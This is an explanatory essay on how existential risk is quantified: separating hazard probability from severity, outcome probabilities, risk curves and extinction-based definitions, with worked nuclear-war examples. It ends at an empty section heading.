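# Existential risk as probability times severity: separating the two terms, estimating them and comparing results

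## The two terms: how likely a threat is and how bad it would be

Existential risk studies compares the small number of threats that could cause worldwide harm and possibly end humanity. They include nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence. Assessing each threat means estimating how likely it is and how bad it would be.

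The two terms can change independently. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the world's nuclear powers hold 12,187 warheads, about 9,745 of them in stockpiles for potential use (AFP, *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*, June 2026). The total had fallen slightly in a year, but the institute's director, Karim Haggag, thought the danger was growing, citing the breakdown of arms control and competition between the great powers. The number of warheads mainly affects how bad a war could become, while the problems Haggag cited mainly affect how likely one is to start.

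Different people also answer the two questions, using different evidence. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate prediction, on how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. Physicists, climate modellers and economists study what a war would do, and their estimates are hardly more certain. For the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a US expert committee traced the causal path from detonations to their effects on the environment and society, and found major uncertainties and data gaps at every stage. The National Academies concluded that these compound along the way, so nobody can put precise numbers on the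 outcome of a given war. According to an opinion piece at Common Dreams, recent research suggests that nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, could kill hundreds of millions or billions of people.

### Hazards, harm and the names for very bad outcomes

A *hazard* is an event or process that could cause great harm. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) uses the word more narrowly. Its definition covers natural, technological and human-made dangers but excludes armed conflict, whereas existential risk researchers count nuclear war as a hazard.

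The *hazard probability* is the chance that the hazard occurs in a stated period, whatever harm follows. The period matters because, as Matthew Bunn (2026) points out in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, even one chance in a thousand per year adds up over the long term. If the annual chance of nuclear war stayed at that level for a century, the chance of at least one war would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

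*Severity* is the amount of harm if the hazard occurs, measured in a stated unit, often deaths. A Lancet commission of 37 experts instead used disability-adjusted life years, which count the years of healthy life lost to early death or illness. This let the commission compare nuclear war with tobacco and obesity on one scale (Benton, 2026, *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*). Some philosophers count lost future value, which includes the lives of people who would never exist if humanity died out.

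A hazard can vary in severity. A nuclear war might involve one detonation or thousands, and the number of people killed could also depend on food stocks, government and other features of the societies it struck. Researchers call the features that make a given hazard do more harm *vulnerability*. *Expected severity* is the average of a hazard's possible severities, weighted by their probabilities, assuming the hazard occurs.

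Many authors skip the average and pick an outcome they consider bad enough to study. The least harm that counts as that outcome is the *severity threshold*, which varies widely between authors. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, set the threshold for *global catastrophe* at roughly ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, according to Seth Baum's review of the book. A 2022 forecasting tournament used a threshold of a tenth of humanity dying, which is about eighty times as many deaths.

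*Civilisational collapse* is the loss of the large-scale institutions and systems that most people depend on, with or without later recovery. *Extinction* is the death of everyone. It is the clearest threshold but very hard to study, because it would take events that have been very improbable in the past or have no precedent, according to the 2025 review *Extinction of the human species*. *Existential catastrophe* usually means extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as a collapse without recovery.

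Usage of "existential risk" varies too. In the U.S. Code (2022), the US Congress limited the term to human extinction and used "global catastrophic risk" for anything that could significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale. The same law ordered a government assessment, for which RAND (2024) analysed six hazards, including nuclear war, and estimated both their likelihood and their consequences "where feasible".

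### Multiplying the two terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five widespread technical meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, its statistical expectation value, and the fact that someone is deciding under known probabilities. A forecaster who puts "the risk of nuclear war" at 1% means the probability. Risk analysts more often mean the expectation value, which is the probability multiplied by some measure of severity. According to EncycloReader, a copy of Wikipedia, that usage goes back at least to 1953 and the planning of the Delta Works, the Dutch flood defences. It spread through risk analysis after the 1975 Reactor Safety Study of accidents at American nuclear power plants.

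In symbols:

*R* = *p* × E[*S* | hazard]

Here *R* is the risk, *p* is the hazard probability over the stated period, and *S* is the severity in the analyst's chosen unit. E stands for "expected value", and the vertical bar means "given". So E[*S* | hazard] is the expected severity, which is the average harm across all the ways the hazard could turn out if it occurs. Multiplying it by *p* gives the total expected loss from the war, because the loss is zero if the war doesn't happen.

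A hypothetical war has a 2% chance of occurring in the next 25 years and only three possible outcomes.

| If the war occurs | Probability | Deaths | Probability × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited exchange | 50% | 10 million | 5 million |
| Large regional war | 45% | 100 million | 45 million |
| Global war and famine | 5% | 3 billion | 150 million |

The last column adds up to an expected severity of 200 million deaths. Multiplying this by the 2% chance that the war occurs gives a risk of 4 million expected deaths. This figure is an average over possibilities, and its main use is in comparison. No outcome in this example has four million deaths, since there is a 98% chance of no war and the smallest war kills ten million people.

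Three quarters of the expected severity comes from the row with the smallest probability. An analyst who left that row out as too far-fetched would cut the risk from 4 million expected deaths to 1 million without changing *p*. A very different hazard, such as a disease with a 40% chance of appearing and killing ten million people, also comes to 4 million expected deaths. This is one reason the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick preferred in 1981 to list scenarios, probabilities and consequences separately.

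### What Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed

Much of the published work on existential risk is about *p* alone. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024; first published online in 2019) collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and sorted them by the method behind each number. The methods include philosophical arguments, extrapolation from historical records, fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine into a disaster), expert surveys and prediction markets.

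Beard and colleagues then rated every method on a four-point scale, from Very Low to High, against four criteria: rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and utility for policy and communication. Every method scored Low or Very Low on at least one criterion, and the more rigorous ones tended to be hard to use. This troubled the researchers less than their own field's habit of repeating numbers from poor applications of a method when better estimates existed.

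In 45% of the review's 66 sources, the estimate relied at least partly on the judgment of the author or others, without direct support from a specific model, data set or formal argument. These included every source on artificial intelligence. Formal methods don't guarantee agreement either. Two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the chance of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

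The probability of a one-off event is unavoidably somewhat subjective, because it can't be measured as a frequency over many repetitions. We can't, for example, observe many nuclear-armed centuries and count the nuclear wars. The probability instead expresses how strongly someone believes, given their evidence, that the event will happen, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising that belief as new evidence comes in. Bunn cites one such belief, President Kennedy's guess that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was one in three.

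This is why the Bayesian view of probability dominates the field, as Rowe and Beard (2018) explained in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, a forerunner of the review. Beliefs can still be better or worse founded, and an estimator can be frank about how precise an estimate is. In his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave personal estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years and told readers that the numbers were meant to show the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reproduces the passage.

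Beard and colleagues write that the risk from a threat comes from "multiplying the probability of the threat occurring with its expected severity", and they say they examine only methods for estimating the probability. They add that the probability would be all one needs to know if the severity of all threats were held constant at human extinction. That is a strong assumption, and the probability may not be enough even if it holds.

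Much of their own material does not meet the condition, as they acknowledge. Some of the studies assess extinction, others assess a global catastrophe or a civilisational collapse, and others do not specifically consider severity but are in the review because scholars of existential risk have taken an interest in the scenario. The reviewers warn that for studies that fall short of extinction, the severity is "still to be determined" or at best imprecise. Their definition of existential risk is correspondingly wide, covering extinction, collapse and any major catastrophe that people commonly associate with these. Most of the studies do not quantify the chance of passing even the threshold of collapse, as Baum objected in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*.

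They also generally assume that people will keep reducing each risk about as much as they did at the time of the assessment. They suspect this overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and better governance, but they allow that economic development could raise it by making global systems more fragile.

### Hazard probability and outcome probability

Once an author has chosen a severity threshold, two different probabilities are in play. One is the hazard probability, *p*. The other is the *outcome probability*, the chance that the hazard occurs and its harm passes the threshold. The link between them is the *conditional probability of the outcome*, the chance that the hazard passes the threshold given that it occurs:

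outcome probability = *p* × P(*S* ≥ threshold | hazard)

In the invented war above, *p* stays at 2%, but the outcome probability depends on the threshold. With a threshold of one billion deaths, only the global war counts, so the conditional probability is 5% and the outcome probability is 0.1%. With a threshold of fifty million deaths, the regional war counts as well, so the conditional probability rises to 50% and the outcome probability to 1%. None of the three wars kills everyone, so the outcome probability for extinction is zero.

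An outcome probability can never be higher than the hazard probability for the same hazard and period, and raising the severity threshold can never increase the outcome probability. This gives a quick test of consistency. For example, an estimate that nuclear war has a 3% chance of happening this century is inconsistent with an estimate that there is a 5% chance that a nuclear war will happen and cause a collapse in that time.

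The wording of an estimate often blurs the difference between a hazard probability and an outcome probability. Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), an event notice for a talk, presents the 5% and 1% forecasts as the probability of a large-scale nuclear event by 2045. These are outcome probabilities, though they sound like hazard probabilities, because "large-scale" there means at least ten million deaths. A war that killed two hundred thousand people would not count. By contrast, a 1997 survey asked 11 experts about any use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, whatever the death toll. Their median of 29%, which Williams and colleagues list among earlier forecasts, is a hazard probability.

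Rowe and Beard give an annual chance of one in ten million of an "extinction-level" asteroid impact as an example of a quantified estimate. If "extinction-level" describes the asteroid's size, this figure is the probability of the hazard, and it equals the probability of extinction from such an impact only if every impact of that size would kill everybody.

Better surveys have separate questions about whether a threat occurs and how bad it gets. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its 169 forecasters separate questions about the use of a nuclear weapon that kills more than a thousand people, nuclear catastrophe, and extinction through nuclear war. A pilot study for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise examined how far forecasters and experts agreed on the probability of nuclear use and on the escalation that might follow. If a forecaster gives 10% for nuclear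 use and 1% for nuclear catastrophe over the same period, her implied chance of catastrophe, given use, is 1% divided by 10%, or one in ten.

The division works for one person's beliefs but may not work for a group's medians. Beard and colleagues note that in surveys on superintelligence, multiplying the median chance that it arrives by the median chance that it then causes extinction can give a figure far from the group's median for extinction itself. If three experts put the hazard probability at 1%, 10% and 50%, and the conditional probability of the outcome at 50%, 10% and 1% respectively, their outcome probabilities are 0.5%, 1% and 0.5%. The median of these is 0.5%, but multiplying the two medians, both 10%, gives 1%.

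## Writing the risk down: a product, a threshold probability or a curve

Suppose that hazard A has a 10% chance of occurring in the next fifty years and would kill 10 million people. Hazard B has a 0.0125% (one in 8,000) chance of occurring in the same period and would kill 8 billion people, nearly everyone now alive. Multiplying probability by severity gives one million expected deaths for each, so the two risks are equal under the product formula.

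| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of occurring | 10% | 0.0125% |
| Deaths if it occurs | 10 million | 8 billion |
| Expected deaths | 1 million | 1 million |
| Chance of at least 10 million deaths | 10% | 0.0125% |
| Chance of at least 1 billion deaths | 0 | 0.0125% |

Most people would still want to know which of the two they were facing. Hazard A would leave more than 99% of humanity alive. Hazard B almost certainly won't happen, but if it did, hardly anyone would be left to recover from it. The standard deviation, a measure of how far outcomes stray from their average, is also much larger for hazard B, at about 89 million deaths compared with 3 million for hazard A.

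The hazards rank in opposite orders in the bottom two rows of the table, which are outcome probabilities. Hazard A is 800 times as likely as hazard B to pass a severity threshold of ten million deaths, but only hazard B can pass a threshold of a billion. A *risk curve* shows the probability of passing every level of harm, not just these two.

### Kaplan and Garrick's triplets

The engineers Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each possible course of events gets one line in a list, a "triplet" made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk is the whole list:

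*R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

The hypothetical war from the previous section had a 2% chance of occurring within 25 years. Its triplets are a limited exchange (1%, 10 million deaths), a large regional war (0.9%, 100 million deaths) and a global war with famine (0.1%, 3 billion deaths). These probabilities already include the chance that the war starts, so they add up to 2% rather than 100%.

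Kaplan and Garrick called "probability times consequence" misleading and preferred "probability and consequence". They objected that multiplying equates an unlikely disaster with a likely mishap, as with hazards A and B, and that it reduces a list of several scenarios to its average. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, notes that a single expected value doesn't show whether the risk comes from many small events or from a few large and improbable ones.

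Despite this objection, some risk analysts regard the expectation value as the only correct meaning of "risk", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) instead lists both the triplets and the expected consequences as ways to describe a risk, and treats neither as the risk itself. According to the glossary, expected consequences can be informative for large populations and for individual risk, "but not otherwise". Road deaths in a large country come close to their expected number each year because they result from many separate accidents, whereas the deaths from a single nuclear war would not average out in this way.

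A list of scenarios may be incomplete. Critics of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study said they worried less about the accidents in the analysis than about those the analysts hadn't thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the analyst should add a category called "other" and assign it a probability, as for any other scenario. There is always some evidence about that probability, since no accident of this kind has happened yet. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) later defined risk as the complete set of triplets, or at least a set that includes all the important ones.

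This works better for reactors than for existential risk. A long record without an unforeseen disaster limits how frequent such disasters can be, but it reveals little about how many people one would kill. The analyst has to guess the consequence for "other", and if risk is written as a product, that guess could outweigh every other line.

### Baum's threshold equation

An analyst who cares about one outcome, such as collapse or extinction, can estimate the chance of reaching it instead of calculating an average. Seth Baum's 2020 reply to Beard and colleagues, summarised by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, gives equations for this that work with any threshold.

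Baum writes the outcome probability from the previous section as

P(EC) = P₁ × P₂

where EC stands for existential catastrophe, P₁ is the hazard probability and P₂ is the conditional probability of the outcome. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability. A hazard, *H*, causes an existential catastrophe only if it occurs and its severity, *S*, is at least as great as the threshold, *T*. The chance that both are true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first:

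P(*H* and *S* ≥ *T*) = P(*H*) × P(*S* ≥ *T* | *H*)

To find P₂, the analyst assumes that the hazard has occurred and draws up a probability distribution for its severity. P₂ is the part of that distribution at or above the threshold:

P₂ = ∫ *f*(*s*) d*s*, from *s* = *T* upwards

The probability density *f*(*s*) describes how the total probability of 1 divides among the possible severities. With a short list of scenarios, the integral becomes a sum over the scenarios that reach the threshold. For the invented war and a threshold of one billion deaths, the sum gives a P₂ of 5% and a P(EC) of 0.1%, as before.

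P₂ is a pure number between 0 and 1, whereas severity has a unit such as deaths, so P₁ × P₂ is not "probability times severity", even though P₂ comes from studying severity. P₂ and expected severity can also change by very different amounts. If the global war killed 6 billion people instead of 3 billion, the expected severity of the invented war would rise from 200 million deaths to 350 million, but P₂ at a threshold of one billion would stay at 5%. With a threshold of 100 million, lowering the death toll of the regional war from 100 million to 99 million would cut P₂ from 50% to 5%, but expected severity would fall by less than a quarter of one percent.

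The same notation shows exactly what an analyst gives up by reporting only P(EC). The total expected harm divides at the threshold:

*R* = P₁ × P₂ × E[*S* | *S* ≥ *T*] + P₁ × (1 − P₂) × E[*S* | *S* < *T*]

Both averages assume that the hazard has occurred. For the invented war with a threshold of one billion deaths, outcomes above the threshold contribute 0.1% × 3 billion, or 3 million expected deaths, and outcomes below it contribute another 1 million. Someone who knows only that P(EC) is 0.1% does not know about that 1 million, or whether passing the threshold means one billion deaths or eight billion.

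Baum concludes that nobody can study the probability of existential catastrophe separately from severity, because estimating P₂ requires studying the aftermath, including how well the survivors would cope.

### When nobody knows where the threshold lies

The equation treats *T* as known. That is reasonable when the outcome is defined as a number of deaths, as in the forecasting tournament that used the death of a tenth of humanity as a threshold. It is less reasonable when deaths are a proxy for another outcome, such as a collapse without recovery, because nobody knows how many deaths would cause one. The analyst then has to consider that number as well as how many people the hazard would kill.

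In *Uncertain Human Consequences in Asteroid Risk Analysis and the Global Catastrophe Threshold*, Baum (2018) describes asteroid impacts as probably the best understood global catastrophic risk, but finds that they are still not so well understood because their human consequences are uncertain. He argues that if this is true of asteroids, it is also true of nuclear war and pandemics.

An analyst can deal with an uncertain threshold by giving each candidate a probability, working out P₂ for each one, and taking the weighted average:

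P₂ = Σ P(*T* = *t*) × P(*S* ≥ *t* | *H*)

For the invented war, suppose that the analyst thinks a billion deaths is the likeliest threshold for collapse but isn't sure.

| Deaths needed for collapse | Probability that this is the threshold | Chance that the war kills at least this many | Contribution to P₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 1 billion | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| 5 billion | 30% | 0% | 0% |

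P₂ is now 8%, so the chance of a war that causes a collapse is 2% × 8%, or 0.16%. Most of this risk comes from the possibility that society is more fragile than the analyst thinks likely.

A common shortcut is to average the thresholds and treat the result as certain. The average threshold here is 2.11 billion deaths, which gives a P₂ of 5% and an outcome probability of only 0.1%. The shortcut can also give too high a probability. If the threshold were equally likely to be two billion or four billion deaths, the average of three billion would give a P₂ of 5%, but the correct answer is 2.5%, because the invented war never kills four billion people.

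Baum argues for reducing asteroid risk more aggressively when the human consequences are more uncertain, to err on the side of safety. The arithmetic supports this when the uncertainty raises the outcome probability, as in the table. When the uncertainty lowers that probability, the only argument for doing more is caution itself.

The weighted average assumes that the severity of the war and the threshold are independent, but they may not be. A war that destroyed ports, power stations and governments might kill more people and also make a given number of deaths harder to recover from. The analyst can allow for this by estimating the chance of collapse separately for each scenario. If those chances are 0% for the limited exchange, 10% for the regional war and 70% for the global war, the average weighted by the scenarios' probabilities is again 8%. Anyone who thinks the global war would do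 unusual damage to institutions can raise the 70% without changing the other two figures.

Averaging makes sense only for uncertainty about facts. If one author defines a global catastrophe as ten million deaths and another as the deaths of a tenth of humanity, neither is wrong about the facts, and averaging their thresholds would create a third definition that neither author uses. The analyst should choose one definition or report a result for each.

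### Building a risk curve

With a risk curve, the analyst does not have to choose. Kaplan and Garrick build one by listing the scenarios in order of increasing damage, then adding up their probabilities starting with the most damaging. The last column below shows the result for the invented war.

| Scenario | Probability over 25 years | Deaths | Probability of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
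| Limited exchange | 1% | 10 million | 2% |
| Large regional war | 0.9% | 100 million | 1% |
| Global war and famine | 0.1% | 3 billion | 0.1% |

Plotting the last column against deaths produces a descending staircase. Its height is 2% up to 10 million deaths, 1% from there to 100 million, 0.1% from there to 3 billion, and zero beyond that. Each line in the table stands for a category of wars of different sizes, so Kaplan and Garrick draw a smooth curve through the staircase and treat the steps as an approximation to it. The curve's shape at the highest death tolls, where the data run out, depends on the choice of severity distribution, which can be heavy-tailed.

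To find an outcome probability, the reader picks a threshold on the horizontal axis and reads the height of the curve there. The height is 0.1% at one billion deaths and 1% at fifty million. The height at the far left is the probability that the war does any harm, which here is the hazard probability of 2%. Dividing the height at the threshold by the height at the far left gives Baum's P₂, so for one billion deaths it is 0.1% ÷ 2%, or 5%. Using "more than" a given number of deaths instead of "at least" that number changes the reading only at the edges of the steps.

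The curve also contains the product. The area under it equals the expected harm, as TU Delft's *Risk Curve* states for a system with two possible accidents. The invented war has three steps to add up:

- 10 million deaths × 2% = 200,000
- the next 90 million × 1% = 900,000
- the next 2.9 billion × 0.1% = 2,900,000

The total is 4 million expected deaths, the same as in the previous section. The reason is easiest to see by cutting the staircase into horizontal layers instead of vertical blocks. Each scenario contributes one layer, as thick as the scenario is probable and as long as its death toll. The area of the layer is probability times deaths, and the layers together make up the sum of all the products. For a smooth curve, the equivalent formula is

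E[*X*] = ∫ P(*X* > *x*) d*x*, from *x* = 0 upwards

where *X* is the number of deaths in the period, including zero if the hazard doesn't occur.

This area is hard to judge by eye from a published risk curve because analysts usually plot both axes on logarithmic scales, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. A span from 10 to 100 deaths looks as wide as one from 100 million to a billion, although the second span covers ten million times as many deaths. The lower right-hand corner of such a graph can therefore look negligible even when it accounts for most of the expected harm.

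One curve may also suggest more confidence than the analyst has. According to Kaplan and Garrick, the committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study complained mainly about how uncertain its curves were. Kaplan and Garrick recommend drawing a family of curves instead. They imagine running the same period many times and counting how often each level of damage occurs. Since nobody has done that, the analyst draws several possible curves, each with a level of confidence. On the 90% curve, for example, the analyst is 90% confident that damage of a given size or greater would occur no more often than the curve indicates. Averaging the curves at any level of damage gives a single probability, and the spread between them indicates how far new evidence might move that estimate.

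Deaths may also be the wrong thing to put on the axis, or not the only thing. Kaplan and Garrick allow for several types of damage at once, in which case the curve becomes a surface. Their example is a table for a train carrying spent nuclear fuel, which gives the probability that at least a given number of people would receive at least a given dose of radiation. A similar table for nuclear war could combine deaths with the years society takes to recover. Two wars with the same death toll would then have different positions in the table if only one led to permanent collapse.

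### Choosing between options

If one policy's risk curve is never higher than another's, and is lower somewhere, that policy carries less risk by every measure so far, with a smaller expected harm and an equal or smaller outcome probability at each threshold. Curves that cross are harder to compare. Those for hazards A and B cross at 10 million deaths, where A's drops from 10% to zero and B's continues at 0.0125% as far as 8 billion. Kaplan and Garrick say of such pairs that the risks are clearly different but nobody can readily call one bigger.

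Engineers have often tried to settle such questions by drawing a limit on the graph. TU Delft's best-known example comes from a petrochemical storage facility in Tokyo Bay, where an earthquake could have damaged large tanks on soft ground. The project team had to convince the regulator that the chance of a spill into the bay was small enough. The team plotted the facility's risk alongside the risks of other engineering works around the world, assuming that society already accepted those risks.

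Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that a limit line can lead to contradictory verdicts. An FN curve is a risk curve that plots the frequency of accidents, F, against the number of deaths, N. Evans and Høj (2023) reproduce their counterexample in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*. One system has 0.1 accidents a year, each killing 10 people, and another has 0.01 accidents a year, each killing 100. The limit for accidents that kill at least *n* people is 1/*n* a year, so both systems are exactly at the limit.

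A regulator who assesses the two systems together should double the limit to 2/*n*. The pair then reaches at most 55% of the limit, even though each system separately was exactly at its own limit. Accidents that kill at least 10 people occur 0.11 times a year against a limit of 0.2, and those that kill at least 100 occur 0.01 times a year against a limit of 0.02. Under the original limit of 1/*n*, the pair would fail, because 0.11 is more than 0.1. Neither limit gives the pair the same result as the systems got separately.

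Expected deaths have no such problem. Each system causes an average of one death a year, and together they cause two. The main argument for using the product to make choices is that averages add up however an analyst divides the hazards, even if the hazards are related. Evans and Verlander therefore recommend minimising average harm. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) moved in a similar direction. In its since-withdrawn guidance on major chemical sites, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE derived a limit from a point on an FN curve but preferred expected loss of life for judging individual sites. Research had questioned giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once.

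This does not refute Kaplan and Garrick, who object to the product as a description of risk. A single average describes hazard B poorly, but it can still help someone decide how much to spend on preventing it. Suppose a government can afford to cut either the probability of hazard A from 10% to 9% or that of hazard B from 0.0125% to 0.01%, but not both. The first programme prevents 100,000 expected deaths and the second 200,000. If every death counts equally, the government should choose the second. An official who looked only at the chance of at least ten million deaths would choose the first, since it cuts that chance by 400 times as much. One who looked only at the chance of at least a billion deaths would give the first programme no value.

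The argument requires that the harms from different hazards can be added. Death tolls do not simply add if two hazards strike the same people, because each person can die only once. For independent hazards as improbable as A and B, the correction is only about 125 expected deaths out of 2 million. It grows when the hazards are more likely or when one helps to cause the other.

The unit of harm must also reflect what matters. Someone may think that 8 billion deaths are more than 800 times as bad as 10 million, for instance because they would end human history. The product can allow for this if severity measures badness, or "disutility", instead of deaths. If badness grew as the number of deaths to the power 1.1, hazard B would count for nearly twice as much as hazard A. Evans and Verlander state their rule in terms of expected disutility. The choice of scale is then an ethical judgment, and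 it decides the ranking. Kaplan and Garrick accept that such a function makes crossing curves comparable, but warn that it loses a great deal of information. They prefer to show the decision-maker both sets of curves, say how much more the safer design costs, and ask whether the added safety is worth the money.

A threshold probability suits decisions that depend on a particular level of harm. Planners choosing the size of a food reserve need to know the chance of a famine too large for the reserve to cover, and the average size of a famine is little help to them. Forecasters also need thresholds, because a forecasting question must have a yes or no answer. A threshold is also natural where losses beyond it are different in kind, as many philosophers think extinction is.

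The curve is most useful when readers have different purposes, since each can get a threshold probability or an average from it. It takes more work because it requires an estimate for every level of harm, including levels without precedent.

The reviewers and their critic differ in emphasis on how much of this work is worth doing. Beard and colleagues hold that numbers are needed to set priorities and to trade one risk against another, for example with technologies that can both help and harm. Baum replies that quantifying a risk arguably matters only when it affects a decision. An action that reduced the risk of nuclear war with no downside would be worth taking at any value of P₁ or P₂. He adds that decision-makers are often less interested in the final number than in the analysis behind it, which is a reason to publish the scenarios along with the resulting figure.

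## Setting severity at extinction

Beard and colleagues wrote that if a threat's severity always equalled human extinction, we would only need to know its probability. This shortcut assumes that extinction is so much worse than any smaller disaster that the smaller ones can be left out of the calculation, and that it is about equally bad whichever hazard causes it. The best-known arguments, from the philosophers Derek Parfit and Nick Bostrom, support the first assumption.

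### Parfit's three outcomes and Bostrom's number

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. People agree that each outcome is worse than the one before, but they disagree about which gap is larger. In a world of 8 billion people, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more. But Parfit held that the gap between the two wars was by far the larger, because only the second war prevents all later generations from existing.

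Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of the first war recover. David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticises the conclusions others have drawn from Parfit, retells the story in *High risk, low reward* (2023) and has the recovery take centuries. In a blog post of the same title, he says that civilisation "could, and likely would, be rebuilt". If it never recovered, the first war might destroy nearly as much of the future as the second. Thorstad also lists losses that don't depend on counting unborn people, such as unfinished projects and the end of every culture, of science and of music.

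In 2013, Bostrom estimated the number of future lives that extinction would prevent. In what he called a conservative case, Earth supports one billion people at a time for another billion years, which gives 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the probability of losing this future by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ lives, or 100 million. On these figures, the difference in lives lost between Parfit's two wars is more than a million times the difference between peace and the smaller war.

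Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that Bostrom's tiny change in the total risk could require an enormous change in the risk per century. To last a billion years, humanity has to survive ten million centuries. For the chance of that to reach even 10⁻⁸, the risk of extinction would have to stay below about two in a million per century.

Bostrom also proposed "Maxipok", a rule of thumb that people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule uses only this probability, so it treats severity as having two values. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) quotes his caveat that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

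### Greaves on the definition

Bostrom's rule is about existential catastrophe, and Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that "extinction" is an inadequate definition of that term. Humanity will eventually die out, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the definition would have to specify *premature* extinction. The end of *Homo sapiens* is also not necessarily a loss, because our descendants might evolve into a different species, or other beings with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling might take our place. Her best version of the definition is therefore the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

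Even this version leaves out disasters that might be about as bad. A nuclear war could reduce the survivors to subsistence forever, a totalitarian regime could take permanent control of the world, or climate change could permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support. Greaves also notes that people disagree about whether extinction would be very bad. The answer depends partly on whether it is good to create happy people, how much weight suffering should get, and how much harm humans do to other animals.

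She considers several replacements. Under one, an existential catastrophe is any event that actually causes the loss of most of the future's value. Oddly, helping someone across the road would then count as an existential catastrophe if it led, through some unforeseeable chain of events, to a permanent dictatorship a century later.

Another definition is the destruction of humanity's potential, which Bostrom and Toby Ord favour. If "potential" means the best future still possible, a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown destroys none of it, although Greaves thinks such a takeover should clearly count as an existential catastrophe. The definition also excludes dictatorships if "potential" means how well things would go if humanity acted as well as possible, since the danger of a dictatorship is that people in it don't act that way.

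Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large share of humanity's expected value. Leaving aside permanence, the condition for an event *C* is

E[*V*] − E[*V* if *C*] > α × (E[*V*] − E[*V* if *X*])

where *V* is value, *X* is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. Greaves says 90% or 50% would be reasonable. The word "if" refers to what *C* would cause, as opposed to what it would reveal. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow. The catastrophe is the takeover, and the later discovery that it is permanent is only bad news about it.

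This definition sets a minimum loss, so existential catastrophes can still differ in severity. With α at 50%, one catastrophe could be twice as bad as another without either being worse than extinction. A future full of suffering could be worse than extinction. Defining existential catastrophe as extinction may be too narrow, but it comes closer to giving every such catastrophe the same severity.

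### When the probability is enough

Let *L* be the loss from extinction, in whatever unit the analyst prefers, and let *q* be the outcome probability for extinction. If the analyst counts only extinction, the risk from each hazard is

*R* = *q* × *L*

When *L* is the same for two hazards, it cancels from the comparison:

*R*₁ / *R*₂ = *q*₁ / *q*₂

When severity is set at extinction, a hazard that is twice as likely to cause extinction is twice as large a risk, however bad extinction is. Beard and colleagues are right about this, but the hazard probability, *p*, can't replace *q*. *q* is *p* multiplied by the probability that the hazard causes extinction if it occurs, so comparing hazards by *p* gives the same ratios only if that conditional probability is the same for every hazard. The figures below are invented.

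| Hazard | Chance of occurring this century | Chance of extinction if it occurs | Outcome probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 20% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% |
| Very large asteroid impact | 0.0001% | 1 in 2 | 0.00005% |

The pandemic is four times as likely to occur as the nuclear war, but the war is two and a half times as likely to cause extinction. Rankings also reverse this way in real survey data. The asteroid impact is 200,000 times less likely to occur than the pandemic, but only 40 times less likely to end humanity.

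The equation also omits wars and pandemics that don't cause extinction. Suppose a nuclear war of this kind kills 100 million people on average. With a probability of about 5%, such wars contribute 5 million expected deaths. If *L* is Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, extinction contributes 500 billion, and omitting the smaller wars makes almost no difference. If *L* is only the 8 billion people now alive, extinction contributes 400,000, and the smaller wars account for more than 90% of the total. The probability of extinction is therefore enough only for someone who thinks *L* is enormous or has another reason to set smaller disasters aside.

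### When extinctions differ in severity

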